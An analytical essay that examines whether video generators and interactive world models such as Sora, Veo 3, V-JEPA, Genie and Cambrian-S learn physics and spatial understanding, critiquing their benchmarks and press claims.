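Kang and colleagues attribute the large improvement, from 67% to 10%, to variety rather than the amount of data. The experiment does not fully separate the two, because the networks trained on more combinations were also trained on more videos. But the network trained on six combinations already handled those six well, so a shortage of videos was probably not its main problem. Network size mattered too, since 24% of the videos from a smaller network trained on 60 combinations were still abnormal.

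The networks improved much more at producing events that look possible than at predicting the event that happened. The rise in PSNR from 25.5 to 27.3 means that the squared error fell by only about a third, while the share of abnormal videos fell by 85%. Even with 60 combinations, the squared error was about three times larger for new combinations than for familiar ones (10^0.51 ≈ 3.2). Small differences grow quickly in a chain of collisions, so a generated video can be far from the true one and still be physically possible.

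Sometimes the picture doesn't contain enough information for a correct prediction. When a ball was nearly the same width as a gap, whether it would pass through depended on a difference of about one pixel, and the network could give a reasonable-looking but wrong answer. This gives some support to LeCun's concern about uncertainty in visual data.

### Copying by color before shape

To test the networks on unfamiliar cases, Kang and colleagues trained one only on fast balls moving from left to right. Given a slow ball, it generated one that was too fast. They trained another on the same videos and their mirror images, so that fast balls moved in both directions. Given a slow ball moving right, this network sometimes generated a ball that reversed direction. The researchers suggest that the network was imitating the most similar training example, which was a mirrored one.

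The researchers then tested which features determine a close match. They trained a network on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the opening frames of a red square. In all 1,400 such tests, the network kept the color and turned the square into a ball. When color and size conflicted, it kept the color and changed the size in all 202 tests. When the features were compared in pairs, color was the most likely to be preserved, followed by size, speed, and shape.

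Color and shape always went together in the training videos, so the videos did not show which mattered more. But no object changed shape, so a network that had learned that objects persist would have kept the square. The order, color before shape, may partly reflect how training measures error. Changing an object's color alters all of its pixels, while replacing a square with a ball of the same width alters only about 21% of them (1 − π/4). If so, the order describes how much each feature contributes to the error, and other ways of compressing or comparing videos might change it.

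Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for video generators to discover fundamental physical laws. Their experiments support this for small networks trained on a few kinds of simple motion. They did not test Sora, whose training videos cover far more speeds, objects and arrangements, so more user requests fall between cases it was trained on. On Marcus's prediction, the experiments found that more data did little to improve results for speeds and sizes outside the training range, but more varied data helped a great deal with new combinations.

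### Filmed experiments: Physics-IQ

Testing commercial generators requires real footage. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 small experiments for a benchmark called Physics-IQ. In one, a row of dominoes falls until it reaches a rubber duck. In others, someone drops a kettlebell or a sheet of paper onto a pillow. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos.

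A generator received the first three seconds, or only the last frame of them if it could not accept video, and usually a description that did not reveal the outcome. It then generated the remaining five seconds. Because the camera never moved, any change in the pixels had to come from the experiment. The researchers used this to mark where there was motion in the real and generated videos, and measured the overlap as

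overlap = (area moving in both videos) / (area moving in at least one).

The researchers calculated this once for the whole clip (where things move), once frame by frame (where and when), and once with each place weighted by how long it was in motion (where and how much). A fourth measure, the mean squared error between pixels, penalizes changes such as an object changing color. Two real recordings of the same experiment also differ slightly, so they scaled the combined score so that such a pair scores 100.

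In the test of realism, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was given a real and a generated video and asked which was generated. Accuracy near 50% means Gemini could hardly tell them apart.

| Generator | Input | Overlap: where | Overlap: where and when | Physics-IQ score | Gemini identifies the generated video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Several frames | 0.204 | 0.164 | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere | Several frames | 0.170 | 0.155 | 23.0 | 86.9% |
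| Runway Gen 3 | One frame | 0.201 | 0.115 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| VideoPoet | One frame | 0.141 | 0.126 | 20.3 | 85.4% |
| Lumiere | One frame | 0.113 | 0.173 | 19.0 | 79.8% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | One frame | 0.132 | 0.076 | 14.8 | 81.3% |
| Pika 1.0 | One frame | 0.140 | 0.041 | 13.0 | 80.5% |
| Sora | One frame | 0.138 | 0.047 | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora's videos were the most realistic but had the lowest physics score. That score reflects more than physics, because Sora often cut to a different shot despite instructions to keep the camera still. A cut changes almost every pixel, so it counts as motion everywhere. If the real motion covers 10% of the picture, a single cut limits the first overlap measure to about 0.10, however good the rest of the video is. Motamed and colleagues expect that Sora would score substantially higher if it followed the instruction.

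Sora and most of the other generators were also given only one frame. A single picture of a ball in mid-air does not show how fast it is moving, so several continuations are physically possible and only one matches the film. Two generators came in single-frame and multi-frame versions, and using several frames raised their scores from 20.3 to 29.5 and from 19.0 to 23.0.

A study with human participants largely supports the ranking. Participants who watched blurred clips of 25 experiments judged the real video more plausible than Sora's every time and preferred VideoPoet to Sora in 19 cases. Across four pairs of generators, they agreed with the ranking in 67 of 100 comparisons. The low scores therefore don't come only from cuts and pixel counts. No generator came near the level of a repeated real experiment, though some succeeded in individual cases, such as paint smearing across glass.

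### Does realism go with physical accuracy?

Motamed and colleagues write in their abstract that physical understanding is "unrelated to visual realism", but the statistics behind this are weak. The correlation between the two was −0.46, so more realistic generators tended to have lower physics scores. With only eight generators, though, a correlation has to be above about 0.71 or below about −0.71 to be statistically significant. The result also depends on Sora, the generator with the cuts, because the published scores without it give a correlation of about +0.2. The data are compatible with no relation or a moderate one in either direction.

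Individual videos are better evidence than the correlation across generators. Whatever that correlation is, one video can show that a realistic picture doesn't guarantee correct physics. In one experiment, someone lowers a burning match into water. Runway Gen 3 generated a photorealistic video in which a candle appears and lights. Each frame looks convincing, but the sequence is impossible.

Motamed and colleagues also cite work by Kang and colleagues as a sign that video generators can acquire physical laws with enough data, but Kang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite.

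### Scores that depend on the test

Other benchmarks rely on judgements about the video instead of comparing it with a film. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five laws it does not break. It describes Newton's first law as objects not moving without external forces. Under the actual law, an object keeps its velocity when no force acts on it, so a ball rolling at a constant speed, as in the videos of Kang and colleagues, needs no force. The benchmark's version can be used to check for objects that start moving by themselves, but a high score on it does not measure inertia. Another of the five laws is that liquids do not flow "unnaturally", which is again a judgement of what looks plausible.

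The same generator can score very differently on different tests. *Phantom* (2026) lists physical common sense scores on the benchmark VideoPhy and its successor, VideoPhy-2. The open generator CogVideoX-5B scored 31.4 on the first and 68.42 on the second, while Wan2.2 scored 25.2 and 69.20, so the ranking of the two generators also reverses. A headline writer could cite the VideoPhy-2 scores to claim that video generators mostly obey physics, or the VideoPhy scores to claim that they mostly don't.

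Physics scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. With more detailed prompts, Wan2.2's physics score on VideoPhy rose from 25.2 to 28.6, and its text-matching score rose from 41.5 to 64.7. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a video because the network represents the dynamics of the scene, or just because the prompt said it would. A better test leaves the outcome out of the prompt, as Physics-IQ does, or changes one cause and checks whether the right effect follows, as *PhysResponse* (November 2026) does.

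The survey *World Models* says that video generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behavior but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. This is a fair description, but enforcing physical laws is a demanding standard. A person can catch a ball without applying the laws of motion exactly, so a system could also predict well without hard constraints.

### Sora 2 and the missed basketball shot

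In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI called Sora 2 "more physically accurate" and compared it to GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first ChatGPT. It wrote that the model can generate backflips on a paddleboard that "accurately model the dynamics of buoyancy and rigidity". It also called the model "far from perfect" and repeated that scaling would bring AI closer to simulating reality.

The main example was basketball. In earlier generators, a missed shot might end with the ball jumping to the hoop because the prompt called for a basket. OpenAI says that in Sora 2 the ball rebounds off the backboard. If this happens reliably, it is a real improvement, since the motion stays physically plausible even when the prompt calls for a basket. But basketball footage is full of rebounds, so the example can't show whether Sora 2 has learned how balls bounce in general or only what usually follows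 a missed shot.

OpenAI gave no measurements, although some would be simple to make. In real footage at 30 frames per second, a ball in free flight falls *g*/30² ≈ 1.1 cm farther in each frame than in the one before, whatever its speed. Researchers could check whether balls in generated videos follow this rule when the camera is still and the scale is known, and whether they still follow it for unusual throws.

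OpenAI also wrote that Sora 2's mistakes often appear to be "mistakes of the internal agent that Sora 2 is implicitly modeling". On this reading, when a generated gymnast falls, the gymnast has made an error and the physics is correct. This can be tested, because a gymnast's mistake should still obey the laws of motion, while a mistake by the generator need not. Without such a test, any failure could be blamed on the agent. The announcement reports no experiment on Sora 2's activations, so the claim that it models an agent rests on how the videos look. Sequoia Capital nevertheless promised listeners of *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview with the developers, an account of "spacetime tokens building internal world simulators".

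### Veo 3 as a reasoner

Google DeepMind researchers made a broader claim in 2025, describing the company's video generator Veo 3 as a zero-shot reasoner. This means that it can solve visual problems such as mazes without training on those tasks. A generator can show its answer as a video, for example of a dot moving to the exit. The result is less impressive if the generator gets many attempts. A generator that solves a maze in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). This is LeCun's point about needing only one good sample, but a robot in a real maze would need a way to choose which of the ten to follow.

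*Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) introduces a benchmark for visual reasoning in generated videos. It states that, for the prompt "a basketball bouncing downstairs", Veo 3 can produce sequences that respect gravity and conserve momentum. But the ball's momentum changes at every bounce, because the stairs push it back up. Momentum is conserved only for the ball and the Earth together, and no video shows the Earth's recoil, so the example supports only the claim that the bounce looks right.

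### Meta's rival approach

LeCun's alternative, V-JEPA, predicts missing parts of a video without generating pixels. One network turns video into activations, and another predicts the activations for the missing part. According to Meta, as quoted by Landymore, this lets the system discard unpredictable information and makes training 1.5 to 6 times more efficient.

In 2025, Meta researchers announced that an understanding of intuitive physics emerges from this training. They borrowed a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. For each frame, V-JEPA predicts the activations *ĥ_t* that should come next, and its "surprise" is the distance to the activations *h_t* that the video really produces:

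surprise = average of ‖*ĥ_t* − *h_t*‖.

The researchers test V-JEPA on pairs of matching videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. V-JEPA passes if its measured surprise is higher for the impossible video, and guessing would be right half the time. The Decoder reported that V-JEPA identified implausible events with high accuracy and called this an important step towards AI "with a real understanding of the world".

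Evidence from paired possible and impossible videos is better controlled than a selection of attractive videos, because the two clips in a pair can be almost identical. It supports the claim that training on video can produce expectations about objects without built-in rules, which counts against Marcus's view that learning physics from sense data alone is failing. But passing this test is easier than predicting what will happen. A system passes if its measured surprise is even slightly higher when a ball vanishes than when it reappears. It can do this without accurately predicting the ball's speed or where it should come out.

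The result also did not extend far. On IntPhys 2, a harder set of paired videos that Meta released later in 2025, most of the tested models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people were nearly always right. These results suggest that V-JEPA had formed some expectations about simple scenes. They do not show that LeCun was right about Sora, because a low physics score for generated videos and a high score for choosing between two clips measure different abilities. A direct comparison would give both systems the same pairs of videos and score the generator by its own prediction errors.

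### What became of Sora

In March 2026, OpenAI decided to close Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the product used a lot of computing power that the company wanted for other purposes, and the team would continue "world simulation research" to advance robotics. The website and app closed on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the service that let other companies use the model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later reported a plan to bring it back.

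OpenAI also disbanded its robotics team in November 2026 and moved its members to other groups. The team had grown out of the world simulation programme that had absorbed the Sora team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers began the year assuming that the best way to make progress on robots was to build on models like Sora, but then found that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly.

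These decisions are relevant to OpenAI's forecast of February 2024, which called video generation a promising path to simulators of the physical world. Less than three years later, OpenAI was relying on general-purpose models for the robots that such simulators were meant to help. But the decisions reflect costs and the success of another kind of model, so they do not show that video generators fail to learn physics.

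## Genie and the claim that explorable video is a model of the world

Google DeepMind's Genie lets the user move through a video while the system generates it, whereas people can only watch a Sora video. This brings Genie closer to the narrow sense of "world model", a model that an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced the third version on 5 August 2025, and Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026.

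Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe world models as AI systems that "use their understanding of the world to simulate aspects of it". This wording assumes that the system has the understanding it would need to demonstrate. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the promotional video as telling viewers that these are "not games or videos, they're worlds".

### How Genie generates a world

Genie generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's actions. In symbols, it draws the next frame from

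P(*I*_{t+1} | *I*_1, …, *I*_t, *a*_1, …, *a*_t, text),

where *I*_t is the frame at time *t* and *a*_t is the user's action, such as pressing the key for "left". The procedure runs as follows:

1. The user describes a scene, and the system generates the first frame.
2. The user presses a key or moves the mouse.
3. The system generates the next frame from the description, the earlier frames and the actions.
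4. It adds this frame to the history and returns to step 2.

Genie 3 produces 24 frames a second. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Parker-Holder calls it "more of a language model than a classic video model" because a classic video generator produces the whole clip at once.

Generating video frame by frame lets errors accumulate, since each frame builds on earlier ones. Parker-Holder and Fruchter consider this a harder problem than generating an entire video at once. Suppose every new frame rotates the scene by 0.01 degrees too much. Nobody would notice this in a single frame, but after a minute, or 1,440 frames, the scene would be off by 14.4 degrees. If the errors went left or right at random, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.4 degrees (0.01 × √1440).

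### What the user's actions add

Genie's users choose the actions, so they can run a test that OpenAI did not report for Sora. They can start twice from the same frame, press "left" the first time and "right" the second, and check whether the two continuations differ as they should. In an example quoted in PC Gamer's *Google is back at it with AI*, Google said that Genie 2 has to make the arrow keys move a robot and not the trees or clouds. A system that reliably does this predicts some effects of actions, which is the best argument for calling it a world model.

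But most of these actions only move the camera or a character. A system needs some geometry to predict the view from one step to the left, but it can do this without predicting what happens when someone pushes a table. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list the limited range of actions as a weakness of Genie 3.

Users can also type in changes, such as new weather or a new character. These changes are a weaker test of prediction because the text may already state the outcome, as it can in prompts for video generators. A better test would let the user remove one of a shelf's supports and see whether the shelf collapses.

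### Looking away and coming back

Returning to a place tests both memory and three-dimensional consistency. Oasis, a Minecraft imitation from the company Decart, failed this test. Willison (2024) noted that after the user looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, it lost their previous location and generated a new world. Genie 2 could preserve some things that had left the view. In one example, pyramids behind the player were still in the same place when the player looked back.

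To demonstrate Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter show three frames of a Greek temple, taken over 40 seconds. The trees to the left of the building stay the same although they go in and out of view. The two researchers call this consistency an "emergent capability" and contrast Genie 3 with methods such as Gaussian splatting, which keep a tree in place by storing an explicit three-dimensional representation of the scene. The result is impressive because Genie 3 stores no such representation.

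A scene that looks the same when the camera returns to it doesn't show that Genie has built a three-dimensional layout of its own. Genie 3 generates new frames by referring back to old ones, so it could largely be copying the earlier picture. It is harder to show the temple correctly from a new angle when the user comes back by another route, because no old frame shows that view. Changes that happen out of sight are harder still. If a candle is burning when the user leaves the room, it should be shorter when they return, but a copied frame would show it at its old height.

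A test of whether a scene stays the same when the user returns to it also needs a control. Two forests generated separately from the same prompt would look alike, so some of the similarity between visits comes from the prompt. If the similarity score were 0.80 between visits and 0.75 between two separate forests (invented numbers), memory would account for very little of the similarity between visits. Neither the Genie 3 announcement nor the Genie 4 product page reports such a comparison, or how often scenes stay the same when the user returns. The temple is a single example, and Google DeepMind states that it shortened the sequences shown on the Genie 4 page.

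### Where the two minutes come from

Genie 3 was supposed to stay consistent for a few minutes, but much of the coverage of Genie 4 describes two minutes as double Genie 3's limit. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for two minutes, while The Hans India's *Google Genie 4 Turns Text Into Interactive Worlds* gives two minutes as the length of a session. The product page mentions no two-minute limit and lists "a few minutes" of continuous interaction, the same phrase Google DeepMind used for Genie 3.

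The confusion arises from three different quantities: how long the user can keep going, how long the scene stays consistent, and how far back the system's memory extends. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) describes a prototype based on Genie 3, opened to paying subscribers in the United States, that adds another limit by capping each generation at 60 seconds. TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* reports on a talk Google gave at GDC, a conference for game developers.

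| System | Quantity | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | Consistency | Up to a minute; most examples 10–20 seconds | Google, quoted by PC Gamer |
| Genie 3 | Interaction | A few minutes | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3 | Consistency | Several minutes ("largely") | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3 | Visual memory | Up to a minute | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3, public prototype | Length of a generation | 60 seconds | Rivas and colleagues |
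| Genie 3 | Consistency | About a minute | Google's talk, reported by TechSpot |
| Genie 4 | Interaction | A few minutes | Google DeepMind |
| Genie 4 | Consistency | Up to two minutes | Gangwar |
| Genie 4 | Length of a session | About two minutes | The Hans India |

NDTV attributes the claim that Genie 4 doubles Genie 3's limit to the news site TechCrunch. Two minutes is double only if Genie 3's limit was one minute, which matches its visual memory, the cap on the prototype and the figure from the talk, but not the "several minutes" in the announcement. The coverage most likely compared Genie 4 with one of the one-minute figures, so the two-minute figure does not mean that Genie 4 is worse than Genie 3.

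One minute of memory also covers only a short walk. A user who walks away at 1.4 metres per second for 30 seconds gets 42 metres from the starting point, and by the time they return at the same speed, the system's last view from that point is a minute old.

### The Gemini models behind Genie 4

Genie 4 relies on other models to help keep its worlds coherent. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini Omni "anchors simulations in real-world appearance and behavior", while other Gemini models supply reasoning that helps maintain coherence and continuity. Gangwar names Gemini 3.8 Flash as a guiding agent that breaks the user's request into smaller steps, tracks the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and adjusts the steps if the user asks for something unplanned. NDTV quotes Google DeepMind as saying that Gemini also "monitors and steers the scene" between the user's inputs.

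Having Gemini send instructions to Genie is a sensible way to build the product, but it makes the demonstrations harder to interpret. Suppose someone knocks over a glass in a generated kitchen, and water spreads across the table and drips onto the floor. Genie may have predicted this from the earlier frames, or Gemini may have instructed it to show the water dripping. Researchers could find out by running the same scenes with Gemini switched off. Without that comparison, the coherence of the video is evidence about the combined system, but only weak evidence about what Genie has learned.

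The problem is most serious in Google DeepMind's robotics example. Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a robot's task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. If a caption describes the robot picking up a cup, the video may show the robot succeeding because of the caption. A simulator is useful for checking a plan only if it can show the plan failing, for example when the cup is too heavy or the grip too weak.

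Google DeepMind is open about this division of labour. The Indian Express quotes its view that "hybrid world models", which combine the reasoning of language models and code with simulation in pixels, are a promising path. Some of what Genie 4 does may therefore not be physics learned from video.

### From plausible scenes to learned physics

On the product page, Google DeepMind promises "plausible cause-and-effect sequences" and environments where objects collide and water flows. Its summary of the announcement advertises "advanced physics". The product page admits these limits:

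- Visual details and object permanence drift over time, more so in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around.
- Complex interactions between users, several independent agents and a shared environment are hard to model accurately.
- Real places do not come out with perfect accuracy.
- Text is often legible only if the prompt contains it.
- Interaction lasts a few minutes.
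- Sound is not always accurate.

None of these items directly concerns whether falling or colliding objects move correctly. Rivas and colleagues had warned more explicitly that the Genie 3 prototype's worlds might not always follow real-world physics, but in the same post they wrote that Genie 3's consistency "enables the simulation of any real-world scenario".

Some press accounts dropped the word "plausible". The Indian Express, citing Google DeepMind, wrote that Genie 4 can "accurately simulate aerodynamics, collisions, and more". Gangwar said that world models "build an internal simulation of the environment" and predict how gravity and other forces will evolve. In the headline of *空气动力学、碰撞都能模拟* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 said that Google has written physics into the world model. These claims go beyond what the demonstrations show. Showing that Genie is accurate would require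 comparing its output with real events, as the Physics-IQ tests do for video generators, and showing that it runs an internal simulation would require evidence from its activations.

Accuracy is not defined for many of Genie's worlds. One prompt on the Genie 4 page is for a landscape made entirely of stained glass, including the river and the sky. A glass river has no correct way to flow, so such a world can only be consistent or inconsistent. Shlomi Fruchter, one of Genie 3's developers, calls the system "general purpose" and "not specific to any particular environment" in *DeepMind reveals Genie 3, a world model* (2025). Researchers could compare Othello-GPT's board with the real one. To test Genie the same way, they would have to choose a particular environment whose true state they know.

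Sceptics also drew conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* rightly argues that a system can produce a convincing video of a ball rolling downhill without knowing any physics. It then treats the short duration of Genie's worlds as a further sign that the system doesn't understand the real world. But remembering a scene and predicting physical events are separate abilities. A system could predict the next second of a collision very well and still forget what was behind the user two minutes ago.

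Genie has also improved between versions. In the interview with heise online, before Genie 4, Parker-Holder's team still considered moving people and ambient sound beyond the system's abilities, but Genie 4 generates both.

### Can agents learn in these worlds?

Google DeepMind built Genie mainly to train and test AI agents. If an agent trained in Genie's worlds did better in the real world, that would be strong evidence that these worlds are accurate in the ways that matter for the task.

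As a first step, Parker-Holder and Fruchter generated worlds with Genie 3 and gave SIMA, an agent that carries out instructions in three-dimensional games, a set of goals in each world. SIMA tried to reach them by sending navigation actions to Genie 3. Genie 3 had no information about the goals, so it could not simply generate a video in which the agent succeeds. In this respect the test is better designed than the robotics example for Genie 4, where the generator receives the plan.

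The announcement gives no success rates, though, and the agent already had its skills before the test. The test shows that an existing agent can act in these worlds. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe its purpose as checking whether the worlds are compatible with *future* training. To measure the value of such training, researchers would need to test at least two groups of agents outside Genie, one that had practiced in Genie and one that had practiced the same amount elsewhere.

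Agents trained in Genie need to be tested outside it, because an agent can learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes, as the controller in Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball game did. But their experiment also shows that training in a simulator can work, since the controller's skill carried over to the real game when the simulator was more random. So the errors in Genie's worlds do not rule out useful training, but whether the training is useful has to be tested separately for each task.

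According to heise online, the self-driving car company Waymo uses the same underlying model to simulate rare events, such as an elephant on the road or a tornado. Generated worlds are most attractive for these events because nobody can arrange hundreds of real ones, but that also makes their accuracy hardest to check. Engineers can still use a generated elephant to find faults. If the car's software fails to brake for it, they can investigate the failure even if the elephant walks unrealistically. But if the software passes, that is weak evidence that it would be safe with a real elephant.

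### One name for different products

In June 2026, Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs published the division of world models into renderers, simulators and planners described earlier. Genie's strength is rendering. It is also partly a simulator, because its frames depend on the user's actions. However, it outputs pictures and sound, but an engineer designing a robot's hand needs quantities such as the weight of a cup and the force of the grip. In Google DeepMind's examples, other systems did the planning. SIMA chose the actions in Genie 3, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote the robot's plan for Genie 4.

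The distinction matters to customers. A film-maker trying out camera positions needs a good renderer, and may not mind if a chair changes slightly after two minutes. A carmaker testing its driving software needs to know what happens if the car brakes half a second later, so a beautiful video with the wrong stopping distance would mislead its engineers.

"World model" has nevertheless become the name of a market. The Indian Express reports that the chipmaker AMD bought World Labs for $8.2 billion, that Amazon was in talks to buy Decart, and that the carmaker Rivian acquired the simulation company Third Dimension for testing self-driving cars. The video company Runway sells a competing product called GWM Worlds 2. Parker-Holder told heise online that companies use the term for very different things they are building, and that direct comparisons are hardly possible.

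## Spatial reasoning scores presented as spatial understanding

Google DeepMind supports its claims for Genie mostly with demonstrations, while claims about models that answer questions about space usually rest on test scores, which are easier to check. But a score is evidence of spatial ability only if there is no simpler way to get the answers right. In November 2025, researchers at New York University and Stanford presented a family of video models, Cambrian-S, as a first step towards "spatial supersensing". Later that month, another group showed that one of their two tests required almost no spatial ability, and that the method they designed for the other failed when a video returned to the same rooms.

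### Supersensing and its two tests

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cambrian-S*, define spatial supersensing as the ability to build and update an internal model of the three-dimensional world from a continuous stream of experience, and to predict with it. They write that they "do not claim to realize supersensing here", but their abstract makes a bolder claim, presenting the results as showing that supersensing requires models that "not only see but also anticipate, select, and organize experience".

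Their benchmark, VSI-Super, has two parts. For the recall test, people used an image editor to insert an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, into four frames of an indoor video tour, each time in a different spot. They then joined this tour to others to make a video lasting between ten minutes and four hours. The model has to identify the order in which the bear appeared on the bed, in the bath and so on. It has four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For the counting test, the researchers joined tours of many rooms and asked for the total number of one kind of object, such as chairs.

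Training on 590,000 questions about space was not enough for these tests. Without further help, the largest Cambrian-S model scored 38.3% on recall for ten-minute videos, 6.0% for one-hour videos and zero for longer ones. It scored almost nothing on counting. Yang and colleagues therefore added a method based on surprise, an idea similar to the one behind V-JEPA:

1. The model receives one frame per second, and a small extra network predicts the activations *ĥ* for the next frame.
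2. The system compares them with the activations *h* that the frame really produces: surprise = 1 − *ĥ*·*h* / (‖*ĥ*‖‖*h*‖).
3. For recall, it compresses unsurprising frames and, when its memory is full, drops or merges the least surprising ones. It searches the rest when the question arrives.
4. For counting, it treats a jump in surprise as the start of a new room. It counts the objects seen since the last jump, clears its store and starts again. At the end it adds up the counts.

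With this method, recall no longer collapsed as videos got longer. As a control, Yang and colleagues replaced the prediction error with the plain difference between successive frames, which worked less well at every length. But the comparison with commercial models is less impressive than the abstract suggests. On one-hour recall videos, Cambrian-S scored 40.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 41.5%. Cambrian-S was ahead on longer videos because they exceeded Gemini's input limit. Cambrian-S had a much clearer advantage in counting.

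### Solving the recall test by matching pictures to words

In *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025) built NoSense, a very simple system for the recall test. It uses SigLIP 2, a network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. NoSense scores each frame separately against the name of the odd object and keeps the four best matches. It then compares these frames with the places named in each answer, such as "bed" or "bath", and picks the answer whose order fits best.

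| Video length | NoSense | NoSense, given only the raw question | Cambrian-S with surprise-based memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98.3% | 90.0% | 45.0% |
| 30 minutes | 98.3% | 81.7% | 41.7% |
| 60 minutes | 96.7% | 75.0% | 40.0% |

On two-hour and four-hour videos, NoSense still scored about 95%. It has no language model, does not track objects and stores nothing about how the rooms connect. The only timing information it uses is the order of four frames. It can succeed because each edited frame contains the whole clue, such as a bear and a bath in the same picture. Recognising objects in single pictures is therefore enough to pass a test that was meant to measure memory for a space.

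This doesn't prove that Cambrian-S took the same shortcut, but Udandarao and colleagues consider it plausible because Cambrian-S also searches stored frames for the object in the question.

The Cambrian-S team replied in a letter that Udandarao and colleagues printed as an appendix. They called the experiments sound but disagreed that the result makes the test unsuitable. They compared it to tests that hide a random string in a long document to measure a language model's attention. A search function finds the string at once, they argued, yet nobody considers such tests useless for language models. They also said they had meant the model to watch the video without knowing the question, and admitted they had not explained this clearly.

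NoSense breaks that rule because it needs the object's name to decide which frames to keep. But enforcing the rule would not fix the test, because a system could store about 1,000 numbers for every frame and search them once it is given the name. For a four-hour video at one frame per second, those numbers would take up only 14,400 × 1,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 29 megabytes. A better test would require information that no single frame shows, such as which of two bears was closer to the front door.

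### Counting the same room again

To examine the method used for the counting test, Udandarao and colleagues played each ten-minute video several times in a row. Repeating a video doesn't change the number of different chairs in it, so the answer should stay the same. Cambrian-S's score fell from 42.0% to 3.6% with two repeats and to 0% with five. The score did not collapse on videos of the same length without repeats, so length was not the reason.

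The score slightly exaggerates the failure, because an answer that is off by half or more earns no credit. Cambrian-S's counts grew roughly in proportion to the number of repeats rather than varying at random, as if it had counted eight chairs in each of six showings and reported 48.

The method's shortcut is to assume that nobody returns to a room. This holds throughout the original counting test, where each tour appears once, so adding up the counts room by room gives the right total. The assumption fails when someone walks from the kitchen to the hall and back, and the method cannot detect the return because it clears its store at every jump in surprise. The experiment therefore shows that this counting procedure keeps no lasting map, but not that the model's activations fail to distinguish a familiar room from a new one.

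The Cambrian-S paper acknowledges this limitation. It left out repeated scenes because including them makes a strong, general solution much harder to find, and it says the next version probably needs them. The test also suits the method because odd objects and cuts between unrelated videos are the kind of events that produce surprise. On a real walk, a passing dog may produce surprise, while a new room may produce none.

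*Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (Gu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) has since tested Cambrian-S on unedited real videos. The version trained to predict the next frame scored 33.4 overall and the ordinary version of the same size scored 34.2, so learning to predict frames did not by itself help on natural footage.

### Answering VSI-Bench without the video

Cambrian-S had its best result on an older test, VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about short indoor videos. The questions cover the number, size, distance, direction and order of appearance of objects, as well as room sizes and routes. The largest Cambrian-S model scored 67.5%, compared with 51.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

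A model can answer many of these questions without the video. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. Answers to the size questions are also predictable. For example, the dishwashers in the videos are 90 cm in their longest dimension, give or take 3 cm. Several of these researchers also worked on Cambrian-S.

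The usual check is to ask a model the questions with the video switched off. This finds what the model can already guess, but not what it could learn from patterns in the test. Brown and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter procedure:

1. Split the test questions into five parts at random.
2. Train a language model on the text and answers of four parts, without any video.
3. Test it on the fifth part, and repeat until every part has had its turn.

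On VSI-Bench, this raised the score of a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, from 24.7 to 42.7. Random splits can put questions about the same room in both the training and test parts, but the gain was nearly as large when the researchers kept all questions about a room in the same part (17.0 points instead of 17.9). A simpler statistical model that mostly predicts the typical size of each kind of object scored 61.4% on the size questions. In the Cambrian-S paper, GPT-4o scored 43.8% on those questions with the video, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.3%. The statistical model had the advantage of learning typical sizes from answers in the test itself, but its result shows that a good score on these questions is weak evidence of visual ability.

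To correct the test, the researchers wrote filters that removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, mainly those with predictable answers. The table shows how models did on the original and filtered versions, each with and without the video.

| Model | Original: video | Original: no video | Corrected: video | Corrected: no video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| The same, trained on 10,000 similar questions | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
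| Cambrian-S (pre-release version) | 66.1 | 46.9 | 58.3 | 32.3 |

Training on 10,000 similar questions raised LLaVA-Video's score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. A press office would be overstating the first figure if it called it a leap in spatial understanding, because the gain was nearly as large without the video.

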